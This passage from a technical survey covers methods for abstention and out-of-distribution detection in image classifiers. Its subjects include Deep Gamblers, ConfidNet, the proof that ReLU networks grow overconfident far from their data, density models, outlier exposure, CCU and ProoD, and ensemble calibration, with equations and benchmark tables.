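Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, added abstention to the softmax as an extra class. They treat classification as a horse race. A gambler splits a sum of money among m horses, one per class, and may keep some of it back. A bet on the winner pays o times the stake. Maximising the expected logarithm of the gambler's money is equivalent to minimising

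$$L = -\log\left(p_y + \frac{p_{\text{abstain}}}{o}\right)$$

A network that puts all its probability on abstention has a loss of log o, whatever the true class is. At o = 2.2, the best payoff found for CIFAR-10, this loss is 0.79. If o is greater than m, abstaining is never worthwhile, and if o is below 1, predicting a class is never worthwhile.

The best strategy is easy to calculate when the true probabilities are known. Suppose there are ten classes, the top one has probability p, and the rest of the probability is spread evenly over the other nine. For p above 1/o, the gambler should keep back

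$$\frac{o\,(1-p)}{o-1}$$

With o = 2.2, the gambler should keep back 73% of the money at p = 0.6 and 18% at p = 0.9. The amount kept back ranks such inputs in the same order as the maximum softmax probability. But if an input is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, the gambler should keep nothing back, because betting half on each returns 1.1 times the money whichever wins. A classifier that had to name one class would still be wrong half the time. Abstaining on a two-way tie becomes worthwhile only when the payoff is below 2.

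In theory, then, the abstention score shouldn't improve on plain confidence. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that the best score could be calculated from the class probabilities without training. They attribute their results to better internal features, but their evidence for this is mostly plots in which the classes look more separated.

An abstention class also has a limitation that a separate rejector doesn't. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) gives a case in which a linear predictor and a separate linear rejector succeed, while linear scores with an extra class for abstention fail. To see how this can happen, suppose a vertical line separates two classes and the system should reject everything below a horizontal line. The predictor can represent the vertical line and the rejector the horizontal one, but three linear scores can't produce those regions when the highest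 score determines the output. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) adds that a more complex family of functions removes the problem, so it is less of a concern for deep networks.

Both SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers used the same three image datasets. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers at each coverage.

| Dataset | Coverage | Maximum softmax probability | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers |
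|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.12 |
| | 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.19 |
| | 80% | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| | 70% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 100% | 3.21 | 3.21 | 3.24 |
| | 95% | 1.39 | 1.40 | 1.36 |
| | 80% | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Cats and dogs | 100% | 3.58 | 3.58 | 2.93 |
| | 90% | 1.10 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| | 80% | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.46 |

The relative gains are sizeable but involve few images. At 80% coverage on CIFAR-10, the system answers 8,000 test images, of which it gets about 84 wrong with plain confidence, 69 with SelectiveNet and 53 with Deep Gamblers. The last figure also reflects a better classifier, since Deep Gamblers made fewer mistakes before rejecting anything. Ziyin and colleagues took the other columns from the SelectiveNet paper instead of retraining those networks. The house numbers give a fairer comparison because the error rates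 at full coverage are nearly equal, and there Deep Gamblers still has an advantage over plain confidence. (Other groups later tested these methods independently.)

Ziyin and colleagues also ran a small simulation with unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network on two overlapping clusters centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), then tested it with a third cluster centred on (5, −5). Rejecting by entropy removed the new cluster only after removing most of the other points, while the abstention score removed it about as early as the points between the two classes. But the ideal boundary between the classes, if extended, passes exactly through (5, −5), so inputs there are ambiguous as well as unfamiliar, and correct class probabilities would be close to 50%. A cluster at (5, 5), far from the boundary on one class's side, would have tested unfamiliarity alone.

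### Predicting the true class's probability

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) introduced ConfidNet, a second network that learns to predict the probability a classifier gives to the true class. The classifier is trained first and then frozen, whereas the other three methods change how the classifier learns.

Suppose a classifier assigns an image probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The maximum softmax probability is 0.6 whether or not the classifier is right. The probability of the true class is 0.6 if the first class is correct and 0.3 if the second is. If the true class has a probability above 1/2, the classifier must be right, because no other class can have a higher probability. With K classes, if the true class has a probability below 1/K, the classifier must be wrong. Between 1/K and 1/2, it may be right or wrong.

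The true class is unknown in use, so the second network has to estimate this value. It takes the classifier's internal features as input and produces a score $\hat{c}(x)$. Training minimises the squared error over N labelled examples:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\hat{c}(x_i) - p_{y_i}(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

In a second stage, Corbière and colleagues also adjust a copy of the classifier's feature layers for the new task. The original layers stay fixed, so the predictions don't change. ConfidNet therefore only scores whether those predictions are correct, and any gain must come from ranking them better.

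The squared error is lowest when the score equals the average target for inputs like x. If the classifier's probabilities are correct, that average is $\sum_k p_k^2$. For two classes, this sum ranks inputs in the same order as the maximum softmax probability. ConfidNet can then help only by finding inputs where the classifier's probabilities are wrong.

The gains in ranking were small. Across six tests, the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions rose by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points over the maximum softmax probability, for example from 91.5% to 92.1% on CIFAR-10. A longer follow-up, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020), averaged results over five runs. AURC improved from 0.0127 to 0.0118 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.113 to 0.108 on CIFAR-100, but on the house numbers the change was smaller than the variation between runs.

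Training the second network to predict only "right" or "wrong" gave worse results than training it to predict the classifier's probability for the true class. Corbière and colleagues suggest that this probability carries more information per example, which helps when there are few mistakes to learn from.

### Too few mistakes to learn from

All four methods need examples on which the classifier does badly, but a modern network can classify nearly its whole training set correctly. SelectiveNet's loss then barely depends on which examples are selected, and ConfidNet's targets are nearly all close to 1. DeVries and Taylor found that once the network stopped making mistakes on the training set, their confidence output began giving low scores to easy examples. A likely reason is the budget, which keeps lowering the penalty for hints until the network uses them on some examples.

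In *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) trained correctness scorers on ImageNet with three existing losses, including ConfidNet's. The scorers labelled nearly every prediction trustworthy, including the wrong ones, because most predictions in the training data were correct. This result depends on fixed cut-offs, and a scorer that gives every prediction a high score could still rank correct predictions above wrong ones. Luo and colleagues proposed a loss with separately adjustable slopes for correct and wrong predictions, to push the two groups' scores further apart.

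The obvious remedy is to train the scorer on held-out data, where the classifier makes mistakes at its normal rate. Corbière and colleagues tried this, holding out a tenth of the training images. For each score, the table shows the share of predictions flagged as errors that were wrong, averaged over thresholds.

| Dataset | Maximum softmax probability | ConfidNet, training data | ConfidNet, held-out data |
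|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 47.3% | 59.7% | 38.2% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 36.1% | 45.5% | 31.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 46.2% | 48.6% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.4% | 53.7% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.3% | 73.6% | 73.8% |

When trained on held-out data, ConfidNet did worse than plain confidence on the first three datasets. On MNIST, the classifier was more than 97% accurate on both training and held-out images, so the held-out set, a ninth the size of the training set, contained far fewer mistakes. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 95.6% on the training images and 66.0% on the held-out ones, or roughly 2,000 mistakes among 45,000 training images and 1,700 among 5,000 held-out images. These similar numbers of mistakes may explain why using held-out data did no harm there. A larger held-out set would contain more mistakes but leave less data for training the classifier.

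Another remedy is to make the training images harder. DeVries and Taylor cropped and flipped them and masked random patches, so that the network kept making mistakes. Corbière and colleagues also suggest this for ConfidNet. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called CRL that avoids the shortage of mistakes by ranking examples by how often the network classified them correctly during training. An example that the network learned late then counts as difficult even if the final network gets it right.

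None of these remedies automatically provides examples of the classifier's mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. A scorer for the ape-and-bear classifier may learn from held-out photographs that dark images often lead to errors, but those photographs don't determine its score for an image of a house number. The rejector r(x) = x − 4 has the same problem. It is the best possible rejector for inputs between 0 and 10, but it accepts x = 100 by a wider margin than any input in that range.

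Deliberately varied data can help if the variations resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. Masking part of an ape in a training image may prepare the scorer for apes behind trees, but is less likely to help with house numbers. Later researchers therefore also trained scorers on data from a different source than the classifier's.

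## 2018–2022: Scoring how familiar an input is, and weakening predictions accordingly

Training on familiar data doesn't determine what either a scorer or the classifier itself will output on unfamiliar inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for the most common kind of network, confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction. Over the next few years, several groups tried to measure directly how familiar an input is, and to reject it or weaken the prediction accordingly.

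### Why confidence grows with distance

A ReLU is a unit that passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. For networks built from ReLUs, which include standard ResNets, the proof runs as follows:

1. Each ReLU is either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off stays the same, every logit is a fixed weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. There are finitely many patterns, so they divide the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions.
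2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line can't leave one and come back. After a finite number of crossings, the line enters a region it never leaves.
3. In that last region, the logit of class k is $\alpha s_k + a_k$, where the slope $s_k$ and the constant $a_k$ no longer change. The gap between two logits with different slopes therefore grows in proportion to α.
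4. The class with the steepest slope pulls away from all the others, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

The argument fails only if two classes tie for the steepest slope. That happens in a negligible share of directions, unless two classes have identical weights in the region, which is very unlikely in a normally trained network.

Suppose that, in the last region, the logit for "ape" is 0.3α + 1 and the logit for "bear" is 0.1α + 2. The gap is 0.2α − 1, so confidence in "ape" is 73% at α = 10, 99.3% at α = 30, and more than 99.999999% at α = 100.

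Temperature scaling divides the gap between logits by T. With T = 2, confidence reaches 99.3% at α = 55 instead of α = 30. A higher fixed temperature raises the α at which this happens, but confidence still eventually passes any threshold, and the classifier accepts the input. ODIN's score has the same weakness because it depends on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which also grows with α.

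The softmax alone does not cause high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, in which each logit is a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the training inputs. Far from the data, these functions approach zero, so the logits do too and the class probabilities become equal.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a limited range and an image can't move arbitrarily far away. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they moved the pixel values back into the permitted range, the CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

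### Distance between features

One response leaves the classifier alone and measures how far an input lies from the training classes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the distance from the network's internal features f(x) to the mean $\mu_c$ of each class, and use the nearest class as the score:

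$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

This is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance. The matrix Σ describes how the features vary together within the classes, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where familiar inputs vary little.

Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on images of house numbers, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. The maximum softmax probability rejected 32% of the house numbers, ODIN rejected 87%, and the distance alone rejected 55%. The distance rejected more than ODIN with either of two additions, reaching 92% with an input adjustment like ODIN's and 91% when distances from several layers were combined. With both additions, it rejected 96%.

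Those additions have settings to tune. When Meinke and Hein later used only the last layer, and tuned the method once on general web images instead of separately for each test, its AUROC on the same pair of datasets was 91.5%, below the 95.8% of plain confidence. (Later benchmarks compared distance scores more widely.)

### Density models that rate foreign images higher

In 1994 Bishop proposed distrusting a network wherever the density of its training inputs is low. By 2018 deep generative models could estimate densities for whole images, and Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether this made the proposal workable in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They used Glow, a model that transforms an image by reversible steps, which allows the image's density to be calculated exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and compared the densities of new CIFAR-10 images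 with those of images of house numbers.

The model assigned a higher density to the house numbers than to test images from CIFAR-10, the dataset it was trained on. House numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and CIFAR-10 images 3.46, where a lower figure means a higher density. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the density of a typical house number was about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. Rejecting images below a density threshold would therefore have tended to remove CIFAR-10 images before house numbers.

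A model trained on photographs of clothing also assigned a higher density to handwritten digits than to clothing, and one trained on celebrity faces assigned a higher density to house numbers than to faces. Two other types of generative model showed the same effect. The effect isn't symmetric, because a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher density to CIFAR-10 images.

Glow's density is the product of two factors, one of which measures how much the transformation stretches the space around an image. Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that this factor gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images, but house numbers still had the higher density in a version of Glow where the factor is the same for every image. For that version, they could explain the difference by the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's log density. House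 numbers have similar average pixel values to CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them.

An unfamiliar input can have a higher density than a familiar one if its values vary less. Suppose a model has learned that each of an image's 3,072 values independently follows a normal distribution with variance 1. A familiar input has an average log density of −1.42 per value. An input whose values have the same mean but a tenth of the standard deviation averages −0.92, so its total log density is about 1,500 higher. Its values lie closer to the centre of the distribution, where the density is highest, even though no training input looked like it.

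Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give another reason not to expect much from density. They prove that it ranks inputs in the same order as

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{in})}{p(x \mid \text{in}) + \lambda}$$

for any positive λ. This is the output of an ideal classifier that separates familiar images from uniform random noise. Training against noise offers little reason to separate photographs of animals from photographs of house numbers.

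One fix is to train a second generative model on distorted copies of the training images and use the ratio of the two models' densities. A similar proof shows that this ratio is equivalent to an ideal classifier that separates the two training sets, so its value depends on how well the distorted copies represent the unfamiliar inputs that occur in use. In experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues, these methods did poorly compared with methods that also used class labels. Training the model on real images from other sources was more effective.

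### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a large collection of unrelated inputs to a classifier's training. If $f_k(x)$ is the probability of class k, y the true class of a training input x, and x′ an outlier, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\bigl[-\log f_y(x)\bigr] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log f_k(x')\Bigr]$$

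The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is lowest when the network gives all K classes the same probability on the outlier. For CIFAR networks, the researchers took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web photographs, after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR. They then trained an already trained network for ten more passes through the data with λ = 0.5. This raised the error rate on CIFAR-10 only from 5.16% to 5.27%.

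The table shows how well the maximum softmax probability detected unfamiliar images at the time. False alarms are familiar images that the system rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | False alarms, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | average of eight kinds | 34.9% → 9.5% | 89.3% → 97.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 43.5% → 28.0% | 87.9% → 93.3% |
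| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 69.3% → 42.9% | 71.4% → 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.9% → 62.1% | 75.4% → 75.7% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 800 other ImageNet classes | 67.3% → 11.6% | 72.8% → 97.9% |
| 365 kinds of scene | 69 other kinds of scene | 87.3% → 87.5% | 61.5% → 63.1% |

The method also worked on text. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, using Wikipedia sentences as outliers raised the average AUROC from 82.7% to 97.7%. The method also partly corrected a density model's failure to separate CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers. Training the model to assign lower densities to outliers than to CIFAR-10 images raised its AUROC on this task from 15.8%, far worse than chance, to 75.8%.

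### The down-weighting formula

Outlier exposure teaches one network both to classify and to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, separate the two tasks. Let p(in|x) be the probability that x comes from the familiar distribution. Then the probability of class y is

$$p(y \mid x) = p(\text{in} \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, \text{in}) + \bigl(1 - p(\text{in} \mid x)\bigr)\, p(y \mid x, \text{out})$$

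The classifier supplies p(y|x, in). For unfamiliar inputs, Meinke and Hein assume that nothing favours one class over another and set p(y|x, out) to 1/K:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(\text{in} \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, \text{in}) + \frac{1 - p(\text{in} \mid x)}{K}$$

Suppose a classifier with ten classes is 99% confident about an input, but the familiarity scorer gives the input a 20% probability of being familiar, so p(in|x) = 0.2. The weakened confidence is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8/10 = 0.278. With p(in|x) = 1, the confidence would stay at 99%, and with p(in|x) = 0, every class would get 10%. For any p(in|x) above 0, the predicted class stays the same, because the formula multiplies every class probability by the same positive number and adds the same constant.

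The result can't fall below 1/K, which is awkward if the input belongs to none of the classes, since then every answer is wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues stretch the scale so that it starts at zero:

$$p' = \frac{p - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

This turns 0.278 into about 0.20. If unfamiliar inputs never belong to a known class, the answer has a 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198 chance of being right, so the rescaled number is almost exact here. But it is too low on familiar inputs, where a calibrated confidence of 50% becomes 44% with ten classes and zero with two.

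Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration on test data that was half unfamiliar, counting every answer to an unfamiliar image as wrong. Their measure resembles ECE but squares the gaps before averaging. For a CIFAR-10 network with temperature scaling, the calibration error was 19.4%, and rescaling reduced it only to 17.8%. Outlier exposure alone reduced it to 9.3%, and the two together reduced it to 6.7%. The temperature was fitted only to familiar images, so it could not correct for the unfamiliar half.

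Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal network for the outlier-exposure loss outputs exactly the down-weighted probabilities. At each x, familiar examples pull the output towards p(y|x, in) and outliers pull it towards 1/K. The loss is lowest at the average of the two, weighted by how often x occurs in each group. The weight λ acts as the ratio of outliers to familiar inputs, so setting λ = 0.5 amounts to assuming that one input in three is unfamiliar.

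### What CCU and ProoD can prove

A network trained with outlier exposure is still a ReLU network, so its confidence approaches 100% far from the training data. Meinke and Hein's method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), prevents this by calculating p(in|x) from two density models, one for the familiar data and one for the outliers. Each is a mixture of 100 bell-shaped bumps, and CCU keeps every outlier bump wider than every familiar one. Wider bumps fade more slowly, so the ratio of outlier density to familiar density grows without limit as x moves away from the data. As a result, p(in|x) approaches zero and the confidence approaches 1/K. In the two-class example from Chow's rule, an outlier density centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 would reduce the confidence at x = 10 from almost 100% to 50%.

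CCU also gives a bound for a whole neighbourhood of inputs. If the familiar density is at most b times the outlier density everywhere in the neighbourhood, and λ is the assumed ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs, then no input there has a confidence above

$$\frac{1}{K} \cdot \frac{1 + Kb/\lambda}{1 + b/\lambda}$$

With ten classes and λ = 1, b = 0.011 guarantees a confidence of at most 11%. Meinke and Hein calculated neighbourhoods with this guarantee around 200 images of random noise, and searched them for images on which other methods failed. They tested four methods: a plain CIFAR-10 network, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and outlier exposure. For each method, they found an image in every neighbourhood that scored as more familiar than the median CIFAR-10 image. On ordinary tests, CCU did about as well as outlier exposure. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, CCU had an AUROC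 of 98.2% and outlier exposure had 98.8%.

Mixtures of bumps are too crude to separate one kind of photograph from another, so CCU's guarantees are of little use for images close to the familiar ones. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, replaced the mixtures with a small neural network, the discriminator, which they trained to separate familiar images from outliers. They call the combined system ProoD. Since the classifier's own confidence can never exceed 100%, the down-weighting formula gives

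$$\text{confidence} \le \frac{K-1}{K}\, p(\text{in} \mid x) + \frac{1}{K}$$

With ten classes, if no permitted alteration of an image can raise p(in|x) above 0.2, then none can raise the confidence above 0.28, whatever the classifier outputs. Finding the limit on p(in|x) means calculating, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit of the discriminator can take. These ranges become too wide to be useful in deep networks, so the discriminator has only five layers, though the classifier can be any size.

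ProoD also keeps confidence low far from the data. The discriminator's last hidden layer outputs only zeros and positive numbers, and the researchers force all the weights after it to be negative. If that layer's outputs grow with distance, as they did in every case the researchers checked, the discriminator's logit falls without limit and p(in|x) approaches zero.

The table gives results for a classifier of nine kinds of animals. Each cell shows the ordinary AUROC, then the guaranteed AUROC, which holds even if someone changes every pixel of the unfamiliar images by up to 1% of its range. A zero means the method has no guarantee.

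| Method | Accuracy | Flowers | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 96.3% | 92.3 / 0 | 92.6 / 0 | 92.7 / 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 97.1% | 96.9 / 0 | 99.7 / 0 | 99.9 / 0 |
| Discriminator alone | – | 81.5 / 76.8 | 92.8 / 89.3 | 90.7 / 86.9 |
| ProoD | 97.3% | 96.9 / 57.5 | 99.8 / 67.4 | 99.9 / 65.7 |

ProoD's classifier also trains on outliers and does most of the ordinary detection. The discriminator is mediocre at this alone, but it provides the guarantee. ProoD's guaranteed AUROC of 57.5% isn't much above the 50% that random scores would get, but the other full classifiers in the table have no guarantee.

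Both systems depend on an assumption about how common unfamiliar inputs are, as distance rejection did. The discriminator trains as if half of all inputs were unfamiliar. To assume a different share, Meinke and colleagues add a constant Δ to its logit:

$$\Delta = \log\left(\frac{p(\text{out})}{p(\text{in})} \cdot \frac{\tilde p(\text{in})}{\tilde p(\text{out})}\right)$$

where the tildes mark the new shares. For CIFAR-10 they used Δ = 3, which corresponds to about one unfamiliar input in 21. They chose this value because it gave good detection, not because they knew the true share. For the input with p(in|x) = 0.2, the same shift raises p(in|x) to 0.83 and the weakened confidence from 0.278 to 0.84. A wrong assumption about the share can therefore undo most of the weakening.

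### Rejecting compared with down-weighting

A system with a familiarity scorer can either reject inputs with a low familiarity score, p(in|x), or pass on the weakened probabilities. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two scores are interchangeable for detecting unfamiliar inputs only if one always rises with the other. The weakened confidence depends on the classifier's original confidence as well as on familiarity, so it generally ranks inputs differently from p(in|x).

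A ten-class classifier might be 50% confident about a familiar but blurred animal with p(in|x) = 0.9, and 99% confident about an odd-looking truck with p(in|x) = 0.6. Rejecting the least familiar input first removes the truck. The weakened confidences are 0.46 for the animal and 0.63 for the truck, so rejecting the lowest of these first removes the animal. Familiarity gives the better order for catching unfamiliar inputs, but weakened confidence gives the better order for avoiding wrong answers. Even if every unfamiliar input belongs to no known class, the classifier's answer is right with a probability of 0.45 for the animal and 0.59 for the truck. The AUROCs above measure only how well a score catches unfamiliar inputs, whereas Jaeger and colleagues argue for testing how well it avoids wrong answers.

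Down-weighting predictions and rejecting inputs with a low p(in|x) can be made to accept the same inputs when the classifier is equally confident about all of them. If its confidence is always 99%, accepting answers with a weakened confidence of at least 0.5 is the same as accepting inputs with p(in|x) of at least 0.45. If the next stage only compares the weakened confidence with a fixed cut-off, down-weighting is a reject rule that uses that confidence as its score instead of p(in|x).

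The weakened probabilities are more useful when a later stage can combine them with other evidence. Suppose two cameras photograph the same object, and a smear on one lens makes its image unfamiliar. The classifier gives class A 99% on the smeared image and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes, so the odds of A against B are 891 to 1. On the clear image, the odds are 18 to 1 in favour of B. If all classes are equally common and the two images count as independent evidence, multiplying the odds favours A by about 50 to 1. With p(in|x) = 0.2 for the smeared image, its odds for A fall to about 3.5 to 1, and the combined odds favour B by about 5 to 1. Rejecting the smeared image would leave odds of 18 to 1 for B, but would discard any useful information still in that image.

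Down-weighting also keeps the predicted class. If the unfamiliar input is a new breed of ape, the classifier still predicts "ape" with lower confidence, and a later stage can still use that prediction. The confidence will be too low if the classifier handles new breeds well, because the formula treats every unfamiliar input as uninformative. Down-weighting doesn't help a later stage that looks only at the predicted class, since that class never changes. The lowered confidence also doesn't distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. CCU and ProoD can pass on p(in|x) separately, but a network trained with outlier exposure outputs only the mixture.

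### Letting outliers resemble known classes

Later work questioned the target probability of 1/K for every class. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks whose training outliers include school buses. Outlier exposure trains the network to give all three classes the same probability for a bus, although a bus looks much more like a truck than like a cat or dog. Wan and colleagues argue that this training makes familiar and unfamiliar inputs harder to separate.

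Their method replaces the equal target with a softened version of the network's own prediction, made by dividing the logits by a temperature between 1 and 10. If the logits for a bus are 1, 1 and 5, the network gives "truck" 96%. At a temperature of 4, the target becomes 58% for "truck" and 21% for each of the other two classes. The method learns the temperature during training by pushing the softened predictions towards equality, and then trains the network towards those predictions. It doesn't use the temperature at test time.

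The table gives AUROCs from a standard benchmark. T2FNorm is a training method that uses no outliers.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Plain confidence | T2FNorm | Outlier exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.0% | 92.8% | 94.8% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.7% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.3% | 79.8% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.8% | 82.7% | 81.4% | 86.0% |
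| 200 ImageNet classes | near | 83.3% | 82.7% | 84.5% | 85.6% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | far | 90.1% | 93.4% | 88.2% | 89.2% |

AOE matched or improved on outlier exposure in every row, most clearly for far images with CIFAR-100. Learning the temperature may not matter much, since a fixed temperature of 4.5 gave 85.5% in that row, although results with the fixed temperature varied widely between runs. The theoretical argument is weaker than the experiments because it concerns an upper limit on how far apart the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs can be, and a higher limit doesn't guarantee a larger separation.

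Using outliers no longer guaranteed an improvement. On far out-of-distribution images in the ImageNet tests, both outlier methods had a lower AUROC than plain confidence, and T2FNorm beat all three.

### Unfamiliar inputs unlike the training outliers

In all these methods, the scorer learns only from the outliers in its training set. Bendale and Boult had raised the same objection to adding an "other" class. Bitterwolf and colleagues state that ranking by the learned p(in|x) is optimal for detection if the unfamiliar inputs encountered in use come from the same distribution as the training outliers. For other inputs, success depends on how well the network generalises.

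Training on outliers can generalise surprisingly far. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with web photographs as outliers and tested it on icons and emojis. False alarms fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. Variety in the outliers seems to matter more than their number. A subset of 50,000 images worked almost as well as the usual 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. When the researchers instead used classes from CIFAR-100 as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, detection improved markedly as the number of classes rose from 10 to 30, but hardly at all after 50.

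Training on artificial outliers helps less with other kinds of outliers. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to assign every class equal probability on smoothed noise. Its average confidence fell from 83% to 10% on such noise and from 80% to 33% on house numbers, but stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100 images. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a classifier trained on noisy copies of its own images memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of outliers no better than before.

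Training on varied outlier photographs may not help a network detect new classes that are close to the known ones. In the outlier-exposure results, the CIFAR-100 network barely improved at detecting CIFAR-10 images, and the scene classifier barely improved at detecting new kinds of scene. Meinke and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a different collection of outliers. Outlier exposure raised their CIFAR-100 network's AUROC on photographs of classrooms from 76.4% to 100.0%, but its AUROC on CIFAR-10 went from 77.7% to 77.4%.

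Some good results on near images may also overstate how well outlier exposure works. In the AOE benchmark, the near images for the CIFAR networks include Tiny ImageNet, and the training outliers are other classes from Tiny ImageNet. The classes don't overlap, but the two sets can share traits such as cropping and resolution, and a network could learn to detect those traits rather than unfamiliar objects. That might explain why outlier exposure gained 8 points on near images with CIFAR-100 and less than 4 on far ones, even though near images are usually harder.

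Hein and colleagues' theorem also applies to the familiarity scorer, because an ordinary ReLU discriminator is a classifier with two classes, "familiar" and "unfamiliar". Far from both sets of training data, it assigns one class a probability close to 1, and that class can be "familiar". ProoD's negative weights prevent this at great distances, but they don't help with scans of a disease that was missing from a hospital's training data. Those scans may look much more like the familiar scans than like anything in a collection of web photographs.

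## 2019–2021: What changed test data does to confidence

Guo and colleagues fitted and tested temperature scaling on data from a single distribution. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested it and six other ways of producing confidence on data increasingly unlike the training data. A year later, a Stanford group studied how such a shift affects abstention, comparing the model's own confidence with a scorer trained to predict whether the model's answers were correct.

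### Averaging several networks

Two of the methods in the 2019 study replace one network's probabilities with an average over many. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* introduced the first as a source of confidence in 2016. It trains M copies of a network from different random starting weights and averages their outputs:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)$$

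The copies all fit the training data, but they may disagree on other inputs. Suppose ten copies of the ape-and-bear classifier each give an ordinary gorilla a 95% probability of being an ape, so the average is also 95%. On a badly blurred photograph, six copies are 95% sure of "ape" and four are 95% sure of "bear", so the average for "ape" is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 59%. Each copy on its own is equally confident about both photographs. An ensemble can still be confidently wrong when all its members make the same mistake.

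The second method, Monte Carlo dropout, averages the predictions from many runs of one network, with different random parts switched off in each run. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) interpreted dropout as approximate Bayesian inference, in which a model keeps a range of plausible weights instead of one set. Each run takes as much computation as an ordinary prediction. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks for their ensembles and 128 runs for dropout on images.

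They also tested stochastic variational inference, which learns a distribution for each weight, and versions of it and of dropout that reduce computation by randomising only the network's last layer. The other two methods were the maximum softmax probability and temperature scaling.

### Eighty distorted versions of each test set

For images, they trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet. They distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The distortions don't change an image's true class, so this is covariate shift. The table summarises the ECE over the 80 distorted versions, including the lower and upper quartiles.

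| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout, last layer only | 6.9% | 13.6% | 29.2% | 3.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
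| Ensemble of ten | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

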